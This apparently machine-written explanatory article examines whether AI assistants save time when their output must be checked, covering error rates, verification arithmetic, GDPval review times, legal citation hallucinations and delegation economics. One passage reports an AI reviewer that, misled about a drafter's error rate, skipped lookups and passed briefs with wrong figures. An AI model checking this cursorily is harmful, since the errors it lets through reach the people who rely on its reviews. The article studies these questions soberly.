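# Can an AI assistant be useful when every output must be independently checked?

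## What it means to check an assistant's output

AI assistants are programs, most of them built on large language models, that draft letters, write code, summarise documents and suggest diagnoses. They are sometimes wrong, and their errors tend to look much like correct answers. Courts, professional bodies and the companies that sell them therefore tell users to check an assistant's output before acting on it. Checking takes time and skill, which people hoped the assistant would save. Whether an assistant is still worth having when someone must check everything it produces depends a good deal on what counts as a check.

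An analyst might need a one-page brief giving the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, nine figures in all, taken from the companies' filings. The job would take ninety minutes by hand. An assistant can draft the brief almost at once, but the analyst must then decide whether to look up each figure. In *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on measuring the time AI saves, Lijo (2026) imagines two people in this position. One checks the draft against the filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes.

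The brief is an *output*, a finished piece of work from the assistant that someone will use. A *check* is any work done to find out whether an output is right before anyone uses it. The *error rate* is the share of the assistant's outputs that contain a mistake that matters, before any check, so a brief with two wrong figures counts once. An *escaped error* is a mistake that gets past the check and that someone then acts on, like the two the quick colleague let through. The *cost of an escaped error* is whatever it takes to correct the mistake or live with it, and it often falls on someone other than the person who skipped the check.

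A reader can't tell the error rate from the draft. When Lijo had one of Anthropic's Claude models write 140 briefs of this kind, an automatic audit against the filings found no mistakes that the model had introduced. Even that result shows only, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 2.1%. Rates for legal research can be much higher. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found rates of 17% to 33% for commercial tools designed to retrieve real documents before answering. An error rate applies to a particular tool, kind of task, and date, and somebody has to count the errors to learn it.

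### Three meanings of "independently checked"

In the strictest sense, checking an output means redoing the work without seeing the assistant's answer. The analyst would compile all nine figures from the filings and only then open the draft to compare. That takes the full ninety minutes and a little more, so the assistant saves no time if this check is routine. Hospitals still use it for dangerous drugs. *Independent Double Checks*, from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), describes a pharmacist who works out a chemotherapy dose and a nurse who recalculates it from the original order before looking at what the pharmacist dispensed.

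Research on data entry shows roughly how much longer a more accurate check takes. In *Double Entry*, Maxim, Curtis and colleagues (2015) planted errors in twenty data sheets and randomly assigned 101 undergraduates to one of four ways of finding them. Students who retyped everything, with a program flagging the mismatches, took 45% longer than students who compared screen and paper by eye, but those who compared by eye left 2.4 times as many errors. In *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019) report a larger experiment, with 412 undergraduates, in which retyping was also slower than some alternatives and substantially more accurate than all of them.

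Redoing the work is good at catching random slips, because two people rarely misplace the same digit. It is much worse at catching errors that come from the task itself, such as a confusing label or a hard-to-see decimal point that both people may misread. A filing that prints quarterly and year-to-date totals side by side could mislead the assistant and the analyst in the same way. The final comparison can also fail. *Double-Checking* (David U, 2003) reprints the case of a pharmacist who correctly calculated an infant's dose of interferon as 0.068 mL but typed 0.68. A second pharmacist also calculated 0.068, then misread the 0.68 on the screen as 0.068. Similarly, in the larger data-entry experiment, whenever the students who retyped the data left an error, they had made the two entries match each other instead of the original sheet.

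Checking can also mean the less demanding task of comparing the answer with evidence. The analyst takes each figure in the draft and looks for it in the filing. In Lijo's example, this and the repairs take twenty-eight minutes longer than a quick read, and the time depends mostly on how easy the evidence is to reach. Inspection catches whatever the evidence plainly contradicts, such as transposed digits. It does less well with a figure that appears in a filing but belongs to the previous quarter, because an analyst searching for the number will find it. It also offers little protection against omissions, since a missing figure gives the analyst nothing to look up. The analyst has also already seen the answer, which invites confirmation bias (seeing what one expects to see) and, when the answer comes from a machine, automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over contrary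 evidence).

The phrase can also mean that a different person or system judges the output. For example, a supervisor or a second model reads a brief and approves it or sends it back. This takes the reviewer's time, including time to understand work that somebody else produced. ISMP notes that practitioners are better at detecting other people's errors than their own, but adding a second person doesn't guarantee an independent judgment. In the 2015 data-entry study, the worst of the four methods was the one that used two people, with one reading the sheet aloud while the other watched the screen. It left 4.7 times as many errors as retyping.

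In hospitals, a second check is often not independent of the first. Patient Safety Solutions describes a study in which Johanna Westbrook's team watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in one paediatric hospital. According to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, nurses did the required double check more than 90% of the time, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most of the rest, something the first nurse said or did influenced what the second nurse looked for, and those checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. Similarly, a model that reviews its own work cannot detect the errors it consistently makes, as *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) points out.

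So the property worth having is statistical. An *independent check* is one whose mistakes do not tend to fall on the same outputs as the assistant's mistakes. Any of the three activities can have that property or lack it. The usual arithmetic shows why it matters:

escaped-error rate = error rate × share of errors the check misses

If a pharmacist makes a mistake in 5% of prescriptions and the checker misses 5% of mistakes, 0.25% of prescriptions reach a patient with a mistake. U's column gives this calculation. It holds only if the checker is at least as good at catching the pharmacist's mistakes as at catching mistakes in general. Suppose one in five of the pharmacist's mistakes has a cause that also fools the checker, who still misses 5% of the rest. The checker then misses 24% of the mistakes, and 1.2% of prescriptions go out wrong, nearly five times as many.

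The 5% miss rate is near the favourable end of the range. In a simulation ISMP cites, involving emergency and critical care nurses, a double check caught every wrong vial but only a third of the wrong weight-based doses. A single miss rate doesn't show this variation between types of error.

### Why anyone has to check

An assistant's mistakes can appear anywhere in its output, so the analyst cannot check just one kind of figure. If it got every margin wrong and every revenue figure right, she could look up three numbers and stop. *Adversarial Communication* (Glyph, 2026), an essay by a programmer hostile to these tools, argues that where and how they fail is both uncertain and constantly changing, so users cannot tell in advance which results need attention. How an output looks is also a poor guide to whether it is right. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs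 of Generation* (2026) points out that these systems generate plausibility, while a checker has to establish reliability. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) warn that outputs may seem accurate "because of their level of detail or specificity" and still be materially wrong.

Professional duty is a separate reason to check outputs, and it would remain even if the error rate fell sharply. One software practitioner, in interviews for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), described going through results line by line because "I'm accountable for it". *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* argues that even if AI could verify its own outputs perfectly, high-stakes fields would still need a person who understands the content and accepts responsibility for its use. This is a good argument for having a person sign off,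 but it leaves open how much that person has to check first.

Anthropic tells consumers in its terms not to rely on outputs "without independently confirming their accuracy", and it caps its liability at six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater, as far as the law allows. Most of the loss from an error that the user misses therefore falls on the user or a third party. Under US law, whether medical software counts as a regulated device depends partly on whether clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations.

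The best-documented cases involve lawyers. A New York federal judge ended one attorney's case over false AI-generated citations and ordered the attorney to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them, Law360 reported in *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. In Delaware, a magistrate judge found that three attorneys had broken conduct rules over invented authorities in a brief and imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. The third, local counsel, had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

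The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of such decisions. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 in late December 2025, and the vendor Vaquill (2026) found 2,184 cases listed by October 10, 2026. These cases involve errors that a court noticed and wrote about. They show that mistakes keep reaching courts, but nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were fine, so the count doesn't give an error rate.

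### Comparing whole workflows

People make mistakes in work done without AI, and other people check it. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled studies published between 1978 and 2008. When staff copied information out of medical records, 6.57% of the fields were wrong. Plain typing from a form produced errors in 0.29% of fields, and double entry in 0.14%.

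A brief written without the assistant can't be assumed to be free of errors. The analyst's job is closer to working from medical records than to typing, since it involves finding a number in a long document and deciding that it is the right one. Filings are tidier than medical records, so the 6.57% error rate from that work is probably too high for the brief. But if it did apply, and errors were independent, about 46% of unaided briefs with nine figures would contain at least one error.

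The fair comparison is therefore between two whole workflows, one with the assistant and one without, each with its own errors and its own review, and each followed until someone uses the output. Lijo reduces it to two numbers. Let $T_A$ and $T_B$ be the working time with and without the assistant, and let $D_A$ and $D_B$ equal 1 when the final output contains an error that a blind audit would find. Then

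$$\tau = 1 - \frac{E[T_A]}{E[T_B]}, \qquad \delta = \Pr(D_A = 1) - \Pr(D_B = 1).$$

Here $\tau$ is the share of time saved and $\delta$ is the extra share of outputs that go out wrong. The analyst who checked saved 62% of the time on the ninety-minute job, and the colleague who didn't saved 93%. Only $\delta$ can show whether the extra time spent checking reduced errors. $\delta$ is negative when the assistant and its checker together let through fewer errors than a person working alone.

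If the assistant saves time but lets through more errors, someone has to estimate how much time an error takes to deal with. In Lijo's example, a tool saves eighteen minutes per task and lets through three more errors per hundred tasks. It saves time overall only if each extra error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with, because 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600.

The time an assistant saves is easy to underestimate or overestimate. People working without one check as they write, so a study that timed only formal review would miss some of their checking. With an assistant, some of the time saved may be work shifted to other people. Glyph describes programmers who generate a feature too large for anyone to review properly and hand it to a colleague, whose hours are not counted in the author's total. The problem grows when a document has many readers, because each reader who wants to rely on it has to reconstruct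 the reasoning.

### The strong question and its weaker forms

The strong form of the requirement is that a person must fully check every output before anyone uses it. Glyph holds this view about any result that has consequences: "Not checking some results; checking every result." Each weaker form relaxes one part of the requirement. It may call for checking only some outputs, a sample of them, or only the riskiest parts of each, or it may let a program or another model do the checking.

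Institutions already disagree about how far to relax the checking requirement. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, a tool made for legal work may need less independent verification if a lawyer's earlier experience with it gives a reasonable basis for relying on it. National Law Review's *The American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) calls this wrong because vendors keep changing the tools, so last week's experience may not apply to today's product. The objection is strong against relying on vague familiarity but weaker against relying on a recent, deliberate test on the same kind of document, which the article itself accepts as support for a limited first pass.

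ISMP supports double checks but doesn't want them for every high-alert drug, because staff who are short of time carry them out badly. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a study of AI in regulated firms, found that when a tool gave no confidence signal, reviewers had no basis for checking less than 100% of its output. Requiring the tool to cite sources and state its confidence cut the share they had to check to 49%, though errors exceeded the set tolerance in 3 of 20 configurations.

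People new to the strong requirement tend to say either that checking takes about as much effort as doing the work, so the assistant saves nothing, or that checking is usually far easier. In support of the first view, *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that a researcher needs the same statistical knowledge to verify that an analysis suits its data as to choose the analysis. In support of the second, Lijo reports that experts took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review a finished one, on a set of professional tasks from OpenAI's GDPval benchmark.

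## When checking costs more than the assistant saves

Someone who uses an assistant has to specify the task, wait for the output, check it, and repair whatever the check turns up. The assistant saves time only if all this takes less time than doing the job by hand. Let $H$ be the unaided time, $P$ the time to specify the task, $L$ the wait, $V$ the checking time and $R$ the time to repair a faulty output. Let $f$ be the share of outputs in which the check finds a fault. Then

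$$\text{assisted time} = P + L + V + fR.$$

A more accurate assistant shrinks only the last term. If it never made a mistake, $f$ would be zero, but the user would still have to specify, wait and check. So as long as someone checks every output,

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{H}{P+L+V+fR} \;\le\; \frac{H}{P+L+V}.$$

Lijo calls this limit a ceiling. It is a version of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits the speedup of the whole. If a 60-minute job needs 6 minutes of specifying and waiting and 24 minutes of checking, an assistant can at most double its speed.

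### Review time in GDPval

The 404 minutes of work and 109 minutes of review mentioned earlier come from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of tasks that experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote up from their own work. Other experts then compared unlabelled outputs from people and AI models. The 404 minutes is the professionals' own estimate of how long a task takes, and the 109 minutes is how long graders took the first time they assessed a given task. Both are averages over the 220 tasks used for these comparisons. GPT-5 produced an output in about 4.5 minutes, 90 times faster than the expert.

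That ratio leaves out everything a person does with the output. For a more realistic one, Patwardhan and colleagues imagine an expert who tries the model once, reviews the result and, if it isn't good enough, does the whole job by hand. If the model takes $M$ minutes and the expert accepts a share $w$ of its outputs, the expected time is

$$M + 109 + (1-w) \times 404.$$

The calculation uses the model's win rate against the human expert as $w$, which was 39% for GPT-5. The total is 4.5 + 109 + 246, or about 360 minutes, and the speedup falls from 90 to 1.12. GPT-4o, an older model, won 12.5% of the time. An expert who tried it once on every task would need about 464 minutes per task, a speedup of 0.87, and would be faster working without it.

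Trying once costs $M + 109$ minutes and saves 404 minutes with probability $w$. It therefore pays only when

$$w > \frac{M + 109}{404},$$

which is about 28% with GPT-5's speed. OpenAI's o4-mini, at 29.1%, barely clears the bar. If every attempt has the same chance of success, the threshold is the same for a second or a tenth attempt, because each one costs another review. An expert who keeps trying until something passes does better than with a single try when the model is above the threshold, and worse when it is below.

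| Model | Acceptance rate | Speedup ignoring review | Try once | Keep trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |
| GPT-5.5 (calculated) | 84.9% | – | 2.3× | 3.0× |
| A model that always passes (calculated) | 100% | – | 3.6× | 3.6× |

The last two rows are calculations that reuse the 109-minute review and GPT-5's 4.5 minutes. The acceptance rate for GPT-5.5 is the share of comparisons that the model won or tied, 84.9% according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). Ties probably count in the older figures too, since CoinGeek reported that GPT-5 won or drew 38.8% of the tasks. OpenAI published no GDPval score when it launched the later GPT-6 Astra, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*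 pointed out. Artificial Analysis (2026) tests newer models on its own adaptation of the tasks, but it reports Elo points, which rank models against each other, rather than acceptance rates.

Going from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 roughly doubled the calculated speedup, but even a model that passed every review would increase it by only about another half. To get beyond 3.6×, experts would have to review faster or skip some reviews.

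The lower figures depend heavily on what happens to a rejected output. Patwardhan and colleagues assume the expert throws it away and starts again. When they asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 outputs that had lost, only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and the most common was "acceptable but subpar". If an expert accepted everything above "bad", GPT-5's acceptance rate would be about 82% and its speedup about 2.2×. Lijo varies the time needed to fix a failed draft from none to that of a full redo, which gives GPT-5 a speedup between 1.12× and 3.56×.

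The formula leaves out the time needed to specify the task, because GDPval's instructions already contained the full context. Thirty minutes spent writing them would lower the ceiling from 3.6× to 2.8×. The graders judged which of two or more outputs was better, which may take more or less time than checking one output for mistakes. The 404 minutes include no review of the expert's own work, although a supervisor would often do one, and counting that time would favor the assistant. Patwardhan and colleagues also acknowledge that they leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. About 3% of the ratings of GPT-5's losing outputs identified such mistakes.

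### How long to look

In GDPval's formula, review takes a fixed time and catches everything. Real checkers decide how long to look, and a longer look finds more. Lijo's model of this choice borrows a rule that B. O. Koopman worked out for the US Navy in the 1940s, about searching for something without knowing where it is. If an output contains an error, the chance of finding it within $V$ minutes is

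$$s(V) = 1 - e^{-V/k},$$

where $k$ is the mean time it takes to find an error that is there. With $k$ at 5 minutes, a five-minute check finds 63% of errors and a ten-minute check finds 86%.

Let $q$ be the error rate and $c$ the cost of an escaped error, in minutes of somebody's time. The total cost of a task, including what escaped errors cost later, is then

$$P + L + V + q\,[\,s(V)\,R + (1 - s(V))\,c\,].$$

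After $V$ minutes of looking, the next minute has a chance of about $(q/k)\,e^{-V/k}$ of turning up an error, and each error found saves $c - R$ minutes. It makes sense to keep looking while the chance times the saving is more than the one minute it costs. For the very first minute to be worthwhile, the error rate has to exceed

$$q^{\dagger} = \frac{k}{c - R}.$$

The *break-even error rate* $q^{\dagger}$ is the rate below which the mistakes a check would catch don't justify the time it takes. When the error rate $q$ is higher than this, the best amount of time to spend checking is $V^* = k \ln(q/q^{\dagger})$.

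For example, a task might take 60 minutes by hand, while specifying it to an assistant and waiting for the output takes 6 minutes. The assistant gets 10% of outputs wrong. Repairing an error takes 10 minutes, and an error that the check misses adds 600 minutes. This example assumes for now that work done by hand contains no errors. The table gives the expected minutes per task for someone who checks for the best length of time, when errors are quick to find and when they are slow to find.

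| Expected minutes per task | $k$ = 5 | $k$ = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Specify and wait | 6 | 6 |
| Check | 12.3 | 15.5 |
| Repair | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Cost of escaped errors | 5.1 | 40.7 |
| **Total** | **24.3** | **62.5** |

The assistant saves more than half the time when checking is quick, but using it takes slightly longer than doing the work by hand when checking is slow. It stops saving time once $k$ passes about 35 minutes.

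Most of the loss in the second column comes from errors the checker misses. At 40 minutes per error found, thorough checking isn't worth the time. The checker therefore spends only three minutes more than in the first column and misses about two thirds of the errors. Reducing missed errors to the level in the first column would take 99 minutes of checking, longer than doing the whole job by hand. The worker spends about 22 minutes instead of 60, so the assistant appears to save a lot of time if the errors aren't counted.

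The result in the second case depends heavily on the assumption that people make no errors. If one unaided output in 200 went out with a mistake that wasted the same amount of time, the unaided workflow would average 63 minutes, and working with the assistant would again be very slightly faster.

In the model, someone who checks for the best length of time lets errors through at the rate $q\,e^{-V^*/k}$, which equals the break-even error rate $q^{\dagger}$ regardless of the assistant's own error rate. With $k$ at 5 minutes, the break-even rate in the example is 0.85%. If a new assistant cuts the error rate from 10% to 2%, the best checking time falls from about 12 minutes to about 4, but 0.85% of outputs still go out wrong. Lijo writes that a better model makes the work "faster, not cleaner". Quality starts to improve only when the assistant's error rate falls below 0.85% and checking stops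 altogether.

Making errors easier to find improves both speed and quality. In the example, halving $k$ cuts the total from 24 minutes to 17 and halves the escaped errors. Halving the error rate to 5% cuts the total only to 20 minutes and leaves the escaped errors unchanged.

The exact cancellation depends on the shape of the detection curve, and it fails in Lijo's simulations with other curves. It also requires the checker to decide in advance how long to spend. If the checker instead stops at the first error found, slightly more wrong outputs get through when the assistant is better. The share of outputs that go out wrong rises from 0.60% when the assistant's error rate is 30% to 0.84% when it is 2%.

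A more serious problem is that the curve approaches 100%, which implies that a long enough inspection would find every error. Inspection can miss some errors, such as omissions, no matter how long it lasts. If one error in ten were of this kind, the 24-minute total in the example would rise to about 30, and extra checking would not bring it back down.

Checking can also cost more than it saves when the assistant is already accurate enough. Lijo had Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, draft 20 briefs of nine figures each, and had the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 review them. Sonnet looked up every line and found nothing to correct. It also made no errors when it worked alone, and using both models cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as using Sonnet alone. But only someone who had counted the errors in many earlier drafts could have known the review was unnecessary.

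### Trusting the assistant too much

All this assumes that the checker knows the error rate. Suppose the person in the example believes the assistant is wrong 1% of the time, but the true rate is 10%. They check for less than a minute instead of twelve, and 8.5% of outputs go out wrong. They spend only 7 minutes per task, compared with 19 for a colleague who knows the true rate. But the total rises to about 58 minutes per task when it includes the time someone spends dealing with the missed errors, and nearly all the benefit of the assistant is lost.

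Underrating the assistant wastes much less time than overrating it. In Lijo's model, a checker who believes the error rate is $m$ times lower than it really is loses $k(m - 1 - \ln m)$ minutes per task, as long as they still check a little. In the example, a checker who overrates the assistant tenfold loses 33.5 minutes per task, and one who underrates it tenfold loses 7.

Lijo tested the prediction on an AI reviewer, again Claude Sonnet 5.5, by planting wrong figures in a known share of the briefs. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered everything in the brief. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes of work and each missed error as 10 hours. A full check therefore counted as 27 minutes and was worthwhile when the error rate was above 4.5%.

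When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer did roughly what those prices implied. At a 2% error rate it made no lookups in three quarters of the reviews, and from 10% upwards it always checked every line. It rarely did a partial check, although a single lookup would have caught about a third of the planted errors.

Lijo then gave it 40 briefs with a true error rate of 30% and told it the rate was 3%. It looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When told the correct rate, it let none through. Using the time values in the instructions, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to missed errors.

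Whenever the reviewer looked at a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. The errors escaped because it didn't look at those lines. Lijo also tried a simple remedy, a warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but it barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing, and 17.5% of the briefs still went out wrong.

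This result comes from one model checking one kind of document for planted errors, with the costs written into its instructions. It is fairly good evidence about automated review pipelines set up the same way, but it doesn't show how people behave when a vendor or manager gives them an overly optimistic figure.

An experiment on management consultants by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which Lijo reanalyses, is at least compatible with the same explanation. On a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly, consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. Lijo calculates that using the assistant was worthwhile only if catching and undoing a wrong answer took less than the equivalent of about 48 minutes of a consultant's time. The consultants may have trusted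 GPT-4 too much, or they may have cared little about the result because a wrong answer in an experiment has few consequences for participants. The published data aren't enough to distinguish between these two possibilities.

### The sceptical case in law

The fullest argument that checking cancels the benefit of an AI assistant concerns lawyers. In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) argues that any efficiency a lawyer gains from generative AI brings "a correspondingly greater imperative to manually verify" its output, so that its net value is often negligible. The argument rests on the tools' opacity and lack of a reliable connection to the facts, and on lawyers' duties to be honest and not mislead the court.

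Yuvaraj offers no measurements, so the paradox is a hypothesis about the size of the checking term. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, a practitioner's reply on a Canadian legal site, makes this objection and adds that lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos, expert reports and one another's drafts. In the formula, some of the checking time was always part of $H$, and only the extra checking counts against the assistant. The reply also holds that editing a rough draft is faster than starting from a blank page, even with verification, but it offers no measurements either.

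A commenter on the reply answers that invented cases create checking that lawyers didn't have to do before. A lawyer who finds a case in a textbook or a citator knows that it exists, but one who gets it from a chatbot may search for a long time before concluding that it doesn't. The commenter adds that someone must also find what the assistant left out. The commenter and the reply could both be right about different work, since the commenter concentrates on research for court while the reply criticizes Yuvaraj for giving transactional and in-house lawyers a single paragraph.

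High stakes alone don't produce the paradox. In the 60-minute example, suppose the time lost to an escaped error rises tenfold, to 6,000 minutes. When errors are quick to find, the total rises only from 24 minutes to 36, so the assistant still saves a lot of time, because checking time grows with the logarithm of the stakes. When errors are slow to find, the total rises from 62.5 minutes to 155. Yuvaraj's conclusion therefore holds for legal work that is both high-stakes and slow to check, but finding out how much legal work is like that would require timing lawyers at work.

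Lawyers also rarely know the error rate. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that a lawyer with no evidence about where a tool fails, and no way to test it, has to verify everything or accept a significant risk. This applies even under the American Bar Association opinion that allows less checking after testing, because a tool may do well on one task and badly on another that looks similar. By this argument, much of the checking is needed because lawyers lack information about failures, and published failure rates for particular tasks would reduce it.

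The reply in Slaw also accuses Yuvaraj of treating the technology as if it had stopped improving. Some evidence supports Yuvaraj on general chatbots. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested eight generations of ChatGPT and found no consistent fall in the rate of false legal citations. The courts' share of the checking is also growing, because they receive more filings and each contains more citations. But the practitioner in Slaw already considers it negligent to use a general chatbot for legal research, so the result is weaker evidence about the specialist tools that the reply defends.

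### Glyph's arithmetic

The programmer Glyph, whose view that every consequential result needs checking appeared earlier, has also put the sceptical case as a formula. Glyph (2025), in *The Futzing Fraction*, divides the time a user spends on an assistant by the time it saves:

$$\frac{\text{writing the prompt} + \text{waiting} + \text{checking} + \text{price, as time}}{\text{chance that the output is usable} \times \text{unaided time}}$$

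The assistant wastes time when the fraction, the expected time with the assistant divided by the time without it, is above 1. Glyph's example, which is meant to favour the assistant, is a task that takes 45 minutes without it. Each attempt with the assistant takes about 11 minutes, with 5 to write a prompt, 1 to wait and 5 to check the output. If half the attempts succeed, the fraction is 0.49. If one in four succeeds, it is 0.98, and if one in five succeeds, it is 1.22, so using the assistant is slower than working without it.

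This inverts GDPval's "keep trying" calculation, and the arithmetic is sound. The weak point is Glyph's assumption that the chance of success starts at 50% and falls from there. That was reasonable for many tasks in August 2025, when GPT-5 won or tied 39% of the GDPval comparisons. With GPT-5.5's 84.9%, the fraction in the example would be about 0.29, and checking could take 32 minutes instead of 5 before the benefit disappeared. However, GDPval's tasks come with unusually complete instructions, and a grader's rating is a looser standard than Glyph's, that the task is finished and needs no further prompt.

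Glyph's argument that people underestimate checking time has held up better. A user may remember the prompt that replaced four hours' work and forget the failed prompts before it, which wasted ten minutes each but six hours in total. A trial by the evaluation group METR provides good evidence that such impressions are unreliable, since developers misjudged their own speedup by about 40 percentage points.

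Glyph also points out that checking can take more than one person's time. If a junior programmer believes a wrong answer and builds on it, a senior colleague eventually has to correct the misunderstanding.

In the later essay, Glyph goes further, claiming that verification "often ends up being just as expensive as doing the work". If so, people who profit from AI must be passing the cost of checking on to someone else. That person may be what the writer Cory Doctorow calls a reverse centaur, a worker whose employer gives the interesting part of the job to a machine and leaves the worker to find its mistakes.

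Glyph gives no figures for "often", and GDPval's reviewers needed, on average, only 27% of the time that the experts needed to do the task. But checking time differs a great deal between tasks, so some of the many kinds of work in that average may well fit Glyph's description. The point about who bears the burden doesn't depend on the exact ratio. An assistant can benefit its user but leave the group as a whole worse off whenever the user checks less than the others would want.

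### When someone else bears the loss

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows how this can happen without laziness or misplaced trust. In its model, a worker decides whether to do a task by hand or give it to an AI system, and how much effort to put into verifying the result. The worker gains from a success and loses from a failure, but the institution that employs the worker gains and loses more.

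In the 60-minute example with quick checking, suppose an escaped error loses the organisation 600 minutes, of which only 60 are the worker's. For the worker, the break-even error rate is 5 ÷ (60 − 10), or 10%. This is exactly the assistant's error rate, so checking saves the worker no time on average. The worker uses the assistant without checking and expects to lose 12 minutes per task instead of 60. The organisation as a whole loses 66 on average, more than if nobody had used the assistant. The worker has judged the error rate correctly, so better information would not change the outcome.

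Huang and colleagues find that workers either do the work by hand, hand it over and check it, or hand it over unchecked. A small difference in checking skill can make a worker switch abruptly from one pattern to another. This happens because the worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of tasks handed over, so the best share is always everything or nothing. When Huang and colleagues add a penalty that grows faster as the worker delegates more, some workers delegate only some of their tasks and the jumps become smoother.

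A more capable AI system can make an institution worse off. As the system improves, workers who are bad at checking stop doing the task by hand and pass on its output unread, even while it is still less reliable than they are. Getting slightly better at checking can also do harm if it persuades workers to hand over the task before they can catch enough errors. Workers who check well gain the most from the same system.

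Huang and colleagues illustrate how to fit their model to real data using one clinician from a set of chest X-ray readings. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 44.7% of 38 cases. The AI alone did so in 36.8% of cases, and the clinician with the AI in 39.5%, taking about two thirds as long as without it. From these figures, they infer that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. The pattern fits their theory, but the clinician's scores with and without the AI differ by only two cases.

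In the model, an institution can respond by giving workers a larger share of the benefit when a task succeeds, or by rewarding checking directly if it can observe the effort. Rewarding checking leads more of the model's workers to verify what they hand over and reduces the losses in quality. In practice, visible checking may not be real checking. The nurses described earlier did most of their required double checks, but almost none were independent.

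Penalties encourage checking by making missed errors worse for the worker. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers still check because sanctions, malpractice claims and damage to reputation make skipping the work worse for them than doing it. Invented citations still reach courts, so the threat doesn't persuade every lawyer.

### Checking capacity as the limit

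Checking costs could limit a whole economy as well as a single worker. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), Catalini and colleagues argue that the cost of automating a task falls exponentially, while human biology keeps the cost of verifying the result high. As the gap widens, the limit on growth becomes "human verification bandwidth", meaning how much work people can validate and take responsibility for.

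By GDPval's averages, a copy of GPT-5 running for an eight-hour day would produce about 107 outputs, at 4.5 minutes each, and an expert who did nothing else could review four or five of them. Keeping up with one copy of the model would therefore take 24 experts. An organisation in that position can leave most of the capacity unused or accept unchecked outputs. Catalini and colleagues expect many to accept unchecked outputs, because skipping the check is often rational for the organisation while others bear part of the harm.

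They also expect the number of capable checkers to shrink. People learn to judge work partly by doing it as juniors, and AI takes over junior tasks. Experts also help to automate their own judgment by writing it down.

Checking can also get faster, a point Catalini and colleagues partly accept, since their remedy is to expand verification as AI systems become more capable. If tools or better-presented evidence cut GDPval's review from 109 minutes to 30 without causing reviewers to miss more errors, GPT-5.5's calculated speedup would rise from 2.3× to 4.2×. That is more than a perfect model would achieve with the 109-minute review, which limits the speedup to 3.6×. The shorter review would raise that limit to nearly 12×.

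How quickly this can happen depends on the kind of error. For legal citations, *Who Checks the Citations?* presents an automated checker that looks up sources and found many more of the false citations than simpler systems did. The best model scored 68.8% on F1, a measure that combines the share of bad citations found with the share of warnings that were correct. It was weakest at catching misdescriptions of real cases, the errors most likely to change the outcome of a lawsuit.

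## Which outputs are cheap to check

In the 60-minute example, halving the time needed to find an error saved more time than halving the number of errors did. The time spent finding an error varies greatly between kinds of output and has little to do with how hard the output was to produce.

### Factoring and certificates

In September 2026 Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored RSA-896, a 270-digit number from a public code-breaking challenge. Factoring a number means finding smaller whole numbers that multiply to give it, and RSA encryption is safe only while nobody can factor the numbers used as keys. Weis had Claude adapt existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs). According to a Japanese summary by technews (2026), *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話*, the job used up to 2,048 GPUs in their idle time. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, puts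 the total at ten days and about 30 GPU-years, an average of roughly 1,100 GPUs running at once.

Weis's announcement, *RSA-896* (2026), consists of little more than the number and its two 135-digit factors. A reader can confirm the result by multiplying the factors and comparing the product with the number, which takes a laptop far less than a second.

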